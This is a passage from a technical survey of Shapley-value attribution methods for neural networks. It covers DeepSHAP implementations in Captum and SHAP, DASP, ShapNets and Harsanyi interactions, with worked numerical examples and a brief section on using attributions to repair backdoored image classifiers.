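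Hooks work only on layers defined as separate modules, so they miss a call such as `torch.exp(x)` in the middle of the model's code. The backward pass then uses the ordinary derivative of the exponential, as if the function were a straight line. As of June 2026, Captum handles many of these calls by intercepting common functions while the model runs. It still stops with an error if a model uses the same activation module twice, because the hook keeps only one set of activations.

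For activation functions, Captum's DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, and RevealCancel remains unavailable. For products, divisions and maxima of two changing quantities, the current code averages over the two orders in which the quantities can change, although the documentation still states that DeepLIFT supports only Rescale.

### Products, maxima and softmax

For a product of two numbers, averaging each number's contribution over the two orders in which they can change gives the exact Shapley values of that step. According to a comment in Captum's code, SHAP's DeepExplainer uses the same split. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of such products, so Captum multiplies the change in each matrix by the average of the other matrix's actual and reference values.

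Captum treats a maximum differently depending on how the model computes it. Suppose two numbers rise from reference values of 0 to actual values of 5 and 4. If the model calls PyTorch's `maximum` function on them, Captum attributes 3 to the first and 2 to the second, which are the Shapley values. If a max-pooling layer takes the same maximum, Captum attributes 5 to the first and 0 to the second. The pooling rules in Captum and DeepExplainer both attribute any rise in the maximum to the position with the largest actual value, and any fall to the position with the largest reference value. Neither rule uses Lundberg and Lee's Max SHAP algorithm, which would divide the credit correctly.

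Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. If two scores rise from (0, 0) to (ln 4, ln 2), or about (1.39, 0.69), the first probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Applying Captum's rules by hand gives different attributions for this rise depending on whether the model uses a softmax module or calls the softmax function.

| Calculation | First score | Second score |
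|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.317 | −0.150 |
| Softmax module | 0.167 | 0 |
| Softmax function | 0 | 0.167 |

The module's rule pairs each probability with its own score, so it ignores the effect of the second score on the first probability. The function's rule first subtracts the largest score from every score, which prevents numerical overflow without changing the probabilities. It then breaks softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. After the subtraction, the first score is 0 in both the input and the reference, so its change disappears, and the second score appears to fall from 0 to −0.69. The function's rule therefore credits the second score with raising the first probability, although raising the second score alone would lower that probability.

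Without the subtraction, the same rules would give (0.375, −0.208), which at least has the right signs. Explaining the scores instead of the probabilities avoids the problem at the end of a network, but transformers also use softmax internally.

### What the additivity check can detect

DeepExplainer's attributions should sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background. SHAP checks this by default through the `check_additivity` option. The tolerance is 0.01 in the units of the output, so the check is stricter for a model that predicts house prices in dollars than for one that predicts probabilities.

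Captum can return the discrepancy, called the *convergence delta*, separately for each pair of input and reference. These separate values can reveal errors that would cancel in an average over the background, such as an excess of 1 for one reference and a shortfall of 1 for another.

The additivity check is good at finding unsupported operations. Suppose a model squares a feature that rises from 0 to 3, and the software has no rule for squares. The derivative at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the feature 18 instead of 9, so the check fails. For an unrecognized PyTorch layer, DeepExplainer issues a warning and uses the ordinary derivative. TensorFlow is more likely to stop with an error because it has no entry for the renamed operation.

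Attributions can pass the check even if they divide the correct total wrongly. All three rows of the softmax table sum to 1/6, including the one with the wrong sign. The pooling attributions (5, 0) and Rescale's attributions for functions A and B also pass.

Some failures stop the calculation before it reaches the check. TensorFlow 2 normally runs operations immediately instead of first building a graph of them. DeepExplainer failed to record the operations in this mode, which caused an error. A contributor on GitHub proposed running the model once on the data and recording every operation it calls. The proposal also had to add rules for the additional types of operation that TensorFlow 2 uses.

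Users must also make sure the model is not in training mode. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training, so the input and its reference could pass through different networks. For TensorFlow models, SHAP looks for the relevant settings and turns them off.

### GradientExplainer and GradientShap

GradientExplainer uses ordinary derivatives, so it needs no special rules for products, softmax or attention. SHAP uses 200 random draws per explanation by default. With that many draws, the attribution to $x_1$ for function A with the references (0, 0) and (2, 2) has a typical sampling error of 0.067, which is smaller than the bias of 0.083.

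The `return_variances` option also returns variances for the attributions. These help show whether there are enough draws, but they don't measure the bias. Fixing the random seed makes two runs agree but doesn't make either more precise.

SHAP's DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer can both explain a PyTorch model's output in terms of the activations entering an intermediate layer, if the user supplies that layer along with the model. The players are then neurons rather than input features such as pixels or words, and their reference values are the activations that the background inputs produce. This is useful for finding which parts of a network contribute to a prediction.

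The `local_smoothing` setting, which defaults to 0, adds random noise to the input being explained. GradientShap has a similar option for Gaussian noise, also off by default, and uses five draws per input unless the user asks for more. With the same background, the sampling error is about six times as large with five draws as with 200.

Adding noise to the input can make attributions look smoother, but they then explain the average output over nearby inputs rather than the prediction for the original input. At (0.5, 0.5), function A is exactly at its threshold and outputs 0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature raises the average output to 0.056, because the ReLU replaces negative values with 0 but leaves positive ones unchanged. With the reference (0, 0), the attributions then sum to 0.056 on average instead of 0.

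| Method | Quantity it estimates | Rule | Cost per prediction | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepExplainer | marginal Shapley values | Rescale, with order averaging for some operations | one pass through input and reference for each background input | unsupported operations; wrong splits at max pooling and between layers |
| DeepLiftShap | marginal Shapley values | similar to DeepExplainer | same growth with the background | reused modules; softmax result depends on the code |
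| GradientExplainer | background average of integrated gradients | ordinary derivatives at random points | 200 gradients by default | sampling error; zero gradients for step functions |
| GradientShap | the same average, with optional input noise | ordinary derivatives at random points | five gradients by default | large sampling error at the default; noise changes the target |

Both DeepSHAP programs aim at marginal Shapley values in practice, although SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer still refers to conditional expectations.

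### Shuffled sequences in genomics

Genomics was one of DeepLIFT's first applications, and researchers still use the method to find the short stretches of DNA that drive a prediction. The usual reference is a shuffled copy of the sequence that keeps the frequencies of neighboring letter pairs but breaks up the patterns that proteins bind to.

*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the Python sequence-model analysis toolkit tangermeme, uses a network called BPNet as its example. BPNet reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds. One output, or "head", predicts the total number of sequencing reads in a region, and another predicts their distribution across 1,000 positions. The tutorial inserts a GATA2 binding pattern into a random sequence and uses 20 shuffled references.

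For the total count, tangermeme and Captum produced identical attributions, but Captum reported convergence deltas between −2.3 and −3.8. These deltas came from a correction for the way the model represents DNA. Each position has four inputs, one per letter, with the input for the letter present set to 1 and the others set to 0. Changing an A to a G therefore changes two inputs. The correction combines their effects and calculates a score for every possible letter at that position.

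Captum applied this correction before calculating the delta, so its sum included scores for letters that weren't in the sequence, and the check could fail even when the attributions were correct. Without the correction, the deltas were about $10^{-7}$. tangermeme avoids this problem by running the check before applying the correction.

A real fault appeared in the attributions for the distribution across positions. To explain 1,000 outputs at once, the tutorial reduces them to one number, the sum of each score multiplied by its softmax probability. tangermeme had no rule for this custom step and treated it as linear. Its deltas ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, and it printed a warning.

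Registering the whole step as nonlinear caused an error, because Rescale needs a separate input for each output, while this step turns many scores into one number. Moving the multiplication into its own layer, registering that layer, and leaving the addition outside solved the problem, and the deltas fell to about $10^{-7}$.

This repair restores the total, but the step's attributions are still not exact. Each softmax probability depends on all the scores, while the registered rule attributes every change in a product to the score at the same position. For the two scores in the earlier softmax example, the rule gives attributions of (0.92, 0.23), while the Shapley values are (0.90, 0.25). The difference is small here, but the delta would be near zero even if it were larger.

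### Attention and layer normalization

Transformers combine information from different words, or tokens, through *attention*. For each token, the network calculates a query, and for every token it calculates a key and a value. The product of a query and a key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights $a_j$, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o=\sum_j a_jv_j.$$

Both $a_j$ and $v_j$ depend on the input, so the linear rule with fixed weights does not apply. Averaging over the two orders gives the correct Shapley values for each product alone, but the credit must then pass through softmax and a second product. Even without the softmax, a single term is a nested product, $(qk)v$. If all three factors rise from 0 to 1, $v$ receives 1/2 instead of its Shapley value of 1/3, just as $c$ did in $(ab)c$.

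Many models run the attention step as one fused function for speed. Captum has no rule for this function, so the backward pass uses the function's ordinary derivative. Attributions can differ for a version of the same model that computes the matrix multiplications and the softmax as separate steps.

*Layer normalization* subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Ordinary derivatives are especially unsuitable for this division. Multiplying all the activations by the same number barely changes the normalized values, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. When the reference is zero, the derivative attributions for each normalized value therefore sum to about zero, however much that value differs from its value at the reference.

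For example, normalization turns the activations (3, 1) into (1, −1). It leaves the reference (0, 0) unchanged, because the software adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The first normalized value therefore rises from 0 to 1, and the two activations' Shapley values for that rise are (1.5, −0.5). The derivative attributions are almost exactly (0, 0), because small changes to either activation barely change the normalized pair.

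Captum has no rule for PyTorch's built-in layer normalization, so it uses these derivatives. If the programmer writes the normalization as squares, a reciprocal square root and a product, Captum applies a finite-difference rule to each step, and the result in this example is almost exactly (1.5, −0.5). The additivity check would reveal that the built-in version fails, but not that rewriting the layer could fix it.

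Layer-wise relevance propagation is another approach. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended it to transformers with separate rules for attention and normalization. They split the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two factors, and justify this partly with Shapley values. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither factor contributes without the other, and each receives half.

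The argument for splitting credit equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies requires both to have a reference of zero. Attention weights sum to 1, so a real reference input cannot set them all to zero. Suppose a weight is 0.5 for both the reference and the input, while the value it multiplies rises from 0 to 1. The weight hasn't changed, so all the credit belongs to the value, but AttnLRP still gives the weight half. The equal split is exact for a single product when both references are zero, but it does not make the attributions for the whole transformer Shapley values.

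For softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation at the actual scores. If $z_i$ is a score, $s_i$ its probability and $R_i$ the relevance that reaches this probability, the score receives

$$z_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Big).$$

The subtraction accounts for competition between scores, which Captum's rule for softmax modules does not. However, the approximation depends on the slope at one point, as gradient times input does, so it can miss how the function behaves between the reference and the input.

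AttnLRP treats the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. The remaining calculation is linear, so relevance no longer disappears through the division. In the example above, this gives the exact Shapley values, (1.5, −0.5), but the method is not exact in general.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses a related software problem by running LRP over a model's computation graph. Its rules apply to individual operations, so they depend less on how a programmer has divided the model into layers. This makes LRP easier to use on new architectures, but it doesn't bring the attributions closer to Shapley values.

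### Explanations in deployed systems

Companies often convert a trained network to ONNX, a standard file format that different software can run. The converted file usually contains only the forward calculation, so DeepExplainer cannot run its backward pass. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that constructs the backward calculation itself and saves it in the same file as the model, so a server can return a prediction and its attributions together.

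ONNXExplainer has rules for more than 25 operations. It uses Rescale for most activation functions and what Zhao and colleagues call RevealCancel for softmax and for products whose factors both depend on the input. Its matrix multiplication rule assumes that only one of the two matrices depends on the input, so it does not cover attention.

ONNXExplainer also avoids repeated work by running the network on the input once and storing the reference activations in advance. With five references, SHAP runs the network on the input five times and on the references five times. Zhao and colleagues report speed improvements of up to 500 percent on four image networks. The optimization also reduced memory use. In TensorFlow, for example, the number of references that fit on one GPU rose from 34 to 60 for DenseNet201.

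The ONNXExplainer paper compared the tool's attributions with SHAP's for 500 images, using a tight numerical tolerance. The two agreed on 99.5 percent of values for VGG19, but on only 82.6 percent for EfficientNetB0, the only one of the four networks whose branches multiply each other. In a separate test, people judged the attribution images from the two tools equally good in more than 99 percent of cases. Both comparisons test only whether ONNXExplainer reproduces SHAP's results, so they wouldn't detect an error that both tools make, such as dividing the credit wrongly at a max-pooling layer.

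### Locating faulty neurons

More recently, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used DeepSHAP to find neurons that need repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* presents their method, SHARPEN. One of SHARPEN's tasks is to remove a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes an image classifier choose the attacker's preferred label.

SHARPEN runs DeepSHAP on a clean network and its backdoored version, giving both the same images with the hidden pattern. It treats the activations in each intermediate layer as the players. It first ranks layers by the average absolute difference between the two sets of attributions, then ranks neurons within the most suspicious layers. A search algorithm changes the weights of the selected neurons to remove the backdoor while preserving accuracy.

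On a VGG13 network with one type of backdoor, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack's success rate by 99 percent and accuracy by 0.6 percent. Changing the same number of random neurons reduced the success rate by 0.5 percent, and changing the lowest-ranked ones had almost no effect. These differences are good evidence that the ranking contains useful information about the fault. Finding the neurons took less than eight seconds.

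The result from Sun and colleagues is weaker evidence for DeepSHAP in particular, because they compared its ranking only with random and lowest-ranked neurons. A simpler ranking, such as the difference in raw activations, might have worked as well. The backdoor procedure also requires a clean copy of the network for comparison, and someone who has one could often use it instead of repairing the faulty network.

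## Propagating distributions through the network (2019)

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), a method for estimating a network's baseline Shapley values. The same paper pointed out that the chain rule fails for Shapley values, and DASP avoids it by working forwards through the network instead of passing credit backwards. For a random coalition of a given size, it estimates the mean and variance of each neuron's activation, layer by layer, up to the output. This takes far fewer evaluations than enumerating every coalition, but many more than DeepSHAP.

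### One average for each coalition size

In a random ordering of $n$ features, feature $i$ is equally likely to occupy any of the $n$ positions. If $k$ features come before it, they are a random set of $k$ of the others. The Shapley value is therefore an average over coalition sizes:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\big[f(x_S)\big]\Big),$$

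where $S$ is a random set of $k$ features other than $i$, and absent features are zero. This formula is exact. DASP approximates the two expectations.

The idea comes from voting games, in which a coalition wins if the total weight of its members reaches a quota. In *A linear approximation method for the Shapley value*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2008) estimated players' expected contributions to such games instead of listing the coalitions. A voting game resembles a single neuron that switches on at a threshold, and DASP extends the method to whole networks.

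The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same weight. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with dropout, which switches each input off independently with a fixed probability. If there are 100 inputs and that probability is one half, dropout nearly always leaves between 35 and 65 of them on. A neuron that needs 80 inputs to activate would almost never do so under dropout, but it would activate for about a fifth of the coalition sizes in the Shapley average.

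### A normal distribution for the first layer

Consider one first-layer neuron with bias $b$. Feature $l$ contributes $c_l=w_lx_l$ to its weighted sum if it is present and nothing if it is absent. DASP leaves out feature $i$ and computes the mean and variance of the other $n-1$ contributions:

$$m=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l\ne i}c_l,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l\ne i}c_l^2-m^2.$$

Drawing $k$ of these contributions without replacement gives a weighted sum with

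$$\text{mean}=b+km,\qquad \text{variance}=k\,s^2\,\frac{n-1-k}{n-2}.$$

The last fraction is needed because no feature can enter twice. It reduces the variance to zero when all the other features are present, because only one coalition is then possible. Both formulas are exact, but treating the sum as normally distributed is an approximation, which is reasonable when the sum consists of many contributions of similar size.

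Ancona and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the fraction $(n-k)/(n-1)$, which is correct for drawing from all $n$ features but not from the $n-1$ that remain without feature $i$. This fraction leaves some variance even when all the other features are present, but the difference is small when there are many features.

Adding feature $i$ raises the mean by $c_i$ and leaves the variance unchanged. DASP therefore has two normal distributions for each first-layer neuron, one with feature $i$ and one without it.

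### Moments through the later layers

DASP carries these distributions to the output using *assumed density filtering*, a technique from *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018). Gast and Roth used it to estimate how uncertain a network's prediction is when its input is noisy. The technique treats each layer's activations as independent normal variables, computes the mean and variance that the next layer would produce from them, and treats the results as independent normal variables again. DASP replaces the input noise with the randomness of the coalition.

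For a weighted sum, the new mean is the weighted sum of the means plus the bias, and the new variance is the sum of the variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. For a ReLU whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the moments of the output are

$$\mu'=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

$$\sigma'^2=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\mu'^2,$$

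where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. (Gast and Roth's paper prints $\mu$ instead of $\mu^2$ in the second formula.) The formulas capture an effect that a single input would miss. If the sum entering a ReLU averages zero but varies between coalitions, the ReLU's average output is positive.

Max pooling has a formula for two inputs. If independent normal inputs have means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the mean of the larger one is

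$$\mu_{\max}=\mu_A\Phi(\alpha)+\mu_B\Phi(-\alpha)+\theta\,\varphi(\alpha),\qquad \theta=\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2},\quad \alpha=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\theta}.$$

A similar formula gives the variance. For a larger pool, the method takes the maximum of two inputs, treats it as normally distributed, and then combines it with the next input. The result depends slightly on the order of the inputs. Gast and Roth found that sorting the inputs by their means made no significant difference to their networks' performance, although they did not test Shapley values.

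For each coalition size, DASP subtracts the network's mean output without feature $i$ from its mean output with the feature. The feature's attribution is the average of these differences.

### Three features by hand

The three-feature example used earlier for Rescale and RevealCancel, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ at the input (3, 2, 1), also shows how accurate DASP is. For $x_2$, the other two features contribute 3 and 1, which have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.

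If one of them is present and $x_2$ is not, the sum entering the ReLU is either 1 or −1, so the true average output is 0.5. DASP replaces these two values with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives an average output of 0.40. Adding $x_2$ raises the mean to 2 and the average output to 2.01. The table shows the calculation for each size.

| Other features present | DASP output without $x_2$ | DASP output with $x_2$ | DASP difference | Exact difference |
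|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.01 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.20 | 1.17 |

Only the middle row contains an error, because each of the other rows has only one possible coalition, with either no other features or both. The same calculation for all three features gives the following attributions.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
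| Exact Shapley values | 2.167 | 1.167 | 0.667 | 4 |
| DASP | 2.153 | 1.203 | 0.653 | 4.009 |
| DASP with all variances set to zero | 2.167 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 4.167 |
| DeepSHAP (Rescale) | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 4 |

DASP's total absolute error is 0.06, compared with 0.33 for Rescale. But its attributions sum to 4.009 instead of 4, because the method doesn't enforce efficiency. Using the paper's fraction for the variance changes each attribution by less than 0.003.

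The third row shows the effect of including the variances. Without them, DASP would evaluate the network at points where the other features are all partly switched on, much as integrated gradients does. Including them removes most of the resulting error for $x_2$.

DASP gives the exact Shapley values for functions A and B. With two features, the only other feature is either present or absent, so there is no randomness to approximate. Implementations add a small constant to the variances to keep the formulas numerically stable, which can change the attributions slightly. Adding 0.001 to the variance of the sum entering function A's ReLU changes them from (1.5, 0.5) to about (1.494, 0.506).

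### The number of evaluations

For $n$ features, DASP performs $2n^2$ propagations, two for each combination of feature and coalition size. Its computation therefore grows as $O(n^2)$, whereas that of enumeration doubles with each added feature. Each propagation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary evaluation, because every layer computes both means and variances. By this count, enumeration still takes less computation for up to seven features.

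For a 784-pixel image, using all sizes would require about 1.2 million propagations. DASP can use just $K$ evenly spaced sizes, which reduces the number of propagations to $O(Kn)$. A US patent on the same algorithm, *Techniques for understanding how trained neural networks operate* (2023), reports that the attributions remain about as accurate with $K$ around 10. With $K = 10$, the image would require 15,680 propagations, about as much work as sampling 40 random orderings.

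Skipping sizes adds another error, because a feature's contribution can change sharply at the size where a neuron starts to activate. In the three-feature example, using only sizes 0 and 2 gives (2, 1, 0.5), while using only size 1 gives (2.46, 1.61, 0.96). Skipping sizes is unnecessary with so few features, but the same error can occur in a larger network with a sharp threshold.

The patent's rule for selecting sizes always includes the smallest and largest. With $K=10$, these two receive a fifth of the weight, although there are 784 possible sizes. A PyTorch version of the method, *Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation*, avoids this problem by dividing the sizes into $K$ ranges and taking one from the middle of each.

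### Where the approximations fail

The normal approximation can be poor even with many features. Suppose one of 100 pixels contributes 10 to a neuron's sum, the others contribute nothing, and the neuron has a bias of −5. With 50 pixels present, the sum after the bias is −5 or 5 with equal probability, so the average ReLU output is 2.5. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 2.0, and adding more irrelevant pixels does not reduce the error.

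Convolutional networks make this problem more likely. A neuron with a 5-by-5 filter depends on only 25 pixels, however large the image. In an image of a handwritten digit, many of those pixels may be black and contribute nothing.

DASP also assumes that neurons are independent, which causes a separate error. All the neurons in a layer respond to the same random coalition, so their activations are usually correlated. Chen and colleagues explain that ignoring this correlation makes DASP biased even when it uses every coalition size.

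Splitting the three-feature function into two layers shows the effect. Two linear units each compute $x_1+x_2+x_3$, and the ReLU receives twice the first unit minus the second, minus 2. The function is unchanged, and because the two units are always equal, their combination has the same variance as one unit. DASP treats them as independent and adds four times the variance of the first to the variance of the second, so its estimate is five times the true variance. The attributions change from (2.153, 1.203, 0.653) to (2.088, 1.112, 0.602), and the total absolute error roughly triples.

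This example also shows that DASP lacks implementation invariance, which Ancona and colleagues list as a desirable property. They note that methods based only on evaluating the function have it. They class DASP with the methods that perturb the input, but DASP uses the network's internal layers, so it does not have this property.

The zero reference is easier to change. For a reference $x'$, one can replace each contribution $w_lx_l$ with $w_l(x_l-x'_l)$, add the reference's weighted sum to the bias, and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a change would let DASP estimate marginal Shapley values by averaging over a background distribution. But with 100 references, the image would need about 1.6 million propagations instead of 15,680.

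### Why there is no error guarantee

For their voting games, Fatima and colleagues proved an error bound that shrinks as the number of players grows. This bound does not carry over to DASP, which Ancona and colleagues say is not guaranteed to recover exact Shapley values.

At each layer, assumed density filtering approximates the output with the independent normal distributions closest to what the layer would produce if the previous layer's approximation were correct. But that approximation is usually wrong, and the next layer can magnify the error.

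Each attribution is also a difference between two means, and for one pixel among hundreds, that difference may be tiny compared with either mean. The errors in the two means partly cancel when both propagations distort the output in the same way, but this doesn't always happen. In the three-feature example with one other feature present, DASP overestimates the average output by 0.042 without $x_3$ and by less than 0.001 with it, so nearly all of the first error ends up in the attribution.

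DASP is deterministic, so running it again cannot reveal these errors. Comparing a few of its explanations with a long run of an unbiased sampling method can. Ancona and colleagues made this comparison for DNA sequences and handwritten digits, and used exact enumeration for a dataset with 18 features. DASP was more accurate than the backpropagation methods they tested.

### Software and alternatives

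DASP is harder to apply to a new network than DeepSHAP because every layer needs a rule for propagating means and variances. The original paper covers weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, and the software adds a few similar operations. Ancona and colleagues expected the method to extend to recurrent networks and hoped that better ways of propagating distributions would eventually provide guarantees.

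Ancona released a Keras implementation with *Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation*. The PyTorch version stops with an error when it reaches a layer without a rule. It also calls a first-layer class that the published code does not define, so it needs repair before use.

The patent extends the method to hidden neurons by recording the distributions inside the network as well as at the output. It proposes using the results to find neurons that contribute little and could be removed. It reports no measurements of how well this works.

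Assumed density filtering has also been used to explain predictions without estimating Shapley values. The documentation for keras-adf, a library that implements it, points to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* by Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). Their method looks for a small set of features that keeps the prediction nearly unchanged when the remaining features are random.

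Several sampling methods keep DASP's idea of averaging over coalition sizes but evaluate the original network on real coalitions. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe *stratified sampling*, which divides the samples among groups of coalitions, for example by size, and a method by Okhrati and Lipani based on the multilinear extension. The latter steps through inclusion probabilities from 0 to 1 and draws two random coalitions at each. These methods need no rules for individual layers and don't assume that neurons are independent, but their results vary from run to run.

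Another option is FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values in a single pass. Chen and colleagues consider it promising for deep networks, although training the second network takes a lot of computation and its predictions are still approximate. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) lists DASP among the approximations that its method is meant to avoid by changing the design of the network being explained.

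## Networks built so that Shapley values are cheap (2021–2026)

DeepSHAP, expected gradients and DASP approximate the Shapley values of a trained network without changing it. Since 2021, several research groups have instead changed the model so that exact values take little computation. Some train networks with a restricted structure, and others fit a simpler function to an existing network and explain that function.

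An *additive model* applies a separate function to each feature and adds the results. Features never interact, so each feature's Shapley value is the value of its function at the input minus the function's value at the reference. The methods below are designed to keep some of this simplicity while allowing interactions.

### Modules with two to four inputs

*Shapley Explanation Networks*, by Rui Wang, Xiaoqian Wang and David Inouye of Purdue University, builds networks called ShapNets from small modules. Each module contains an ordinary neural network $f$ that sees only a few features, usually two to four. The module evaluates $f$ for every coalition of those features and outputs their Shapley values instead of $f$ itself. With two features and a reference $(r_1,r_2)$, the first output is

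$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)\big].$$

This takes four evaluations of $f$, and a module with four inputs takes sixteen.

A *shallow ShapNet* applies many modules to overlapping groups of features and adds up the outputs for each feature. The sum of these totals is the network's prediction. Each total is that feature's exact Shapley value, because Shapley values add across modules by linearity and a feature's value is zero in any module that doesn't take it as input.

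However, a shallow ShapNet can only compute sums of functions that each take a few features. For example, with two-input modules it cannot represent the product of three features. Covering every pair of pixels in a 28-by-28 image would take 306,936 modules and still leave out interactions among three or more pixels.

### Why stacking the modules breaks exactness

A *deep ShapNet* passes each feature's Shapley values to the next stage as that feature's new representation. Modules in later stages combine different pairs of features, in an arrangement borrowed from the fast Fourier transform. For 16 features, four stages of eight two-input modules let every feature interact with every other. The user chooses the reference for the first stage, and later stages use zero because a feature at its reference value has a Shapley value of zero.

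The final attributions still sum to the prediction, and a feature at its reference value still receives zero, but the attributions are no longer Shapley values in general. Suppose the first module computes $x_1x_2$ with a reference of (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), it passes on 0.5 for each feature. If the second stage doubles the first feature's attribution and ignores the second's, the prediction is 1 and the final attributions are (1, 0). The whole network computes $x_1x_2$, whose Shapley values at this input are (0.5, 0.5).

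The second stage attributes the 0.5 it receives to the first feature alone, although this number also depends on $x_2$. If the second stage used the second feature's number instead, the network would compute the same function but the attributions would be (0, 1). Like DeepSHAP, a deep ShapNet therefore lacks implementation invariance.

Wang, Wang and Inouye describe the deep form's attributions as similar to the true Shapley values. Their error measure divides the total absolute error by the number of features and by the total attribution. The results look less favorable without the division by the number of features, because the absolute errors add up to about 8 percent of the total attribution on a synthetic dataset, 40 percent on a yeast protein dataset, and 50 percent on a breast cancer dataset. These percentages can exaggerate the errors when positive and negative attributions nearly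 cancel, because the total is then small.

### What ShapNets cost in accuracy

The restricted structure reduced accuracy little, if at all, when the comparison network was of similar size.

| Dataset | Deep ShapNet | Comparable ordinary network | Best published result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 58.5% | 57.6% | – |
| Breast cancer | 95.9% | 96.6% | – |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.50% | 99.17% | 99.84% |
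| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.95% | 91.68% | 96.91% |
| CIFAR-10 (color photographs) | 82.06% | 79.96% | 99.70% |

The comparison on images favors ShapNets because the ordinary networks were convolutional networks without the usual refinements. The models were also small, as shown by the gap of almost 18 points to the best CIFAR-10 result. The largest ShapNet had seven stages with up to 128 channels and processed 32-by-32 images.

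The two tabular datasets are a weak test of how well a model captures interactions between features. An additive model, which ignores interactions, reached 59.7 percent on the yeast data and 96.9 percent on the breast cancer data, more than either kind of ShapNet.

ShapNets also need about four times as much computation as ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters. In a timing test with 16 features, a deep ShapNet produced its own attributions in less than half the time DeepSHAP took to explain the same ShapNet. But DeepSHAP explained an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters in less than half the time the ShapNet took to produce its own attributions. Someone who only wants fast, approximate attributions therefore doesn't need a ShapNet.

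### Training and pruning with attributions

Because the attributions are activations inside the network, training can penalize them directly. Expected gradients have to be sampled at each training step, and penalizing them requires differentiating a gradient. Wang, Wang and Inouye tested two penalties on deep ShapNets. The first penalizes the sum of the absolute attributions, which favors explanations with few important features. The second penalizes the largest absolute attribution, which spreads importance more evenly. They suggest the second for security systems in which an attacker might tamper with any one sensor.

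Both penalties worked as intended. On the breast cancer data, the first raised the sparsity of the attributions from 0.21 to 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy stayed at 96.0 percent. On the yeast data, the second reduced the relative spread of the absolute attributions from 1.05 to 0.77, and accuracy rose from 58.7 to 59.2 percent. In a deep ShapNet, however, the penalties act on approximate Shapley values, so training could lower the penalties partly by moving credit between features in ways that the exact values would not show.

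The same design allows *pruning* during inference, which skips computations that barely affect a particular prediction. Once a feature's representation reaches zero, it stays at zero in all later stages, so the network can skip any module whose inputs are all zero. In practice, the network treats values within a small threshold of zero as zero. On MNIST, it kept almost all its accuracy after losing most of these values, especially if training had penalized the absolute attributions at every stage. The experiment did not measure the time saved.

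### Harsanyi interactions

HarsanyiNet takes a different route to exact values, based on a quantity that the economist John Harsanyi described in 1963. The *Harsanyi interaction* of a group of features is the part of the output that appears only when the whole group is present:

$$I(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{L\subsetneq S}I(L),$$

where the sum runs over all smaller groups $L$ inside $S$, and $I(\varnothing)=0$.

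The three-feature function from the earlier sections, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ at the input (3, 2, 1) with a reference of zero, has the following interactions.

| Features present | Output | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 4 | 4 − (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = −1 |

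When features enter in a random order, an interaction appears at the moment the last member of its group enters. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives an equal share on average:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

For $x_1$, this gives $1+\tfrac22+\tfrac12-\tfrac13=2.17$. The other two features receive $\tfrac22+\tfrac12-\tfrac13=1.17$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac13=0.67$. These are the exact Shapley values.

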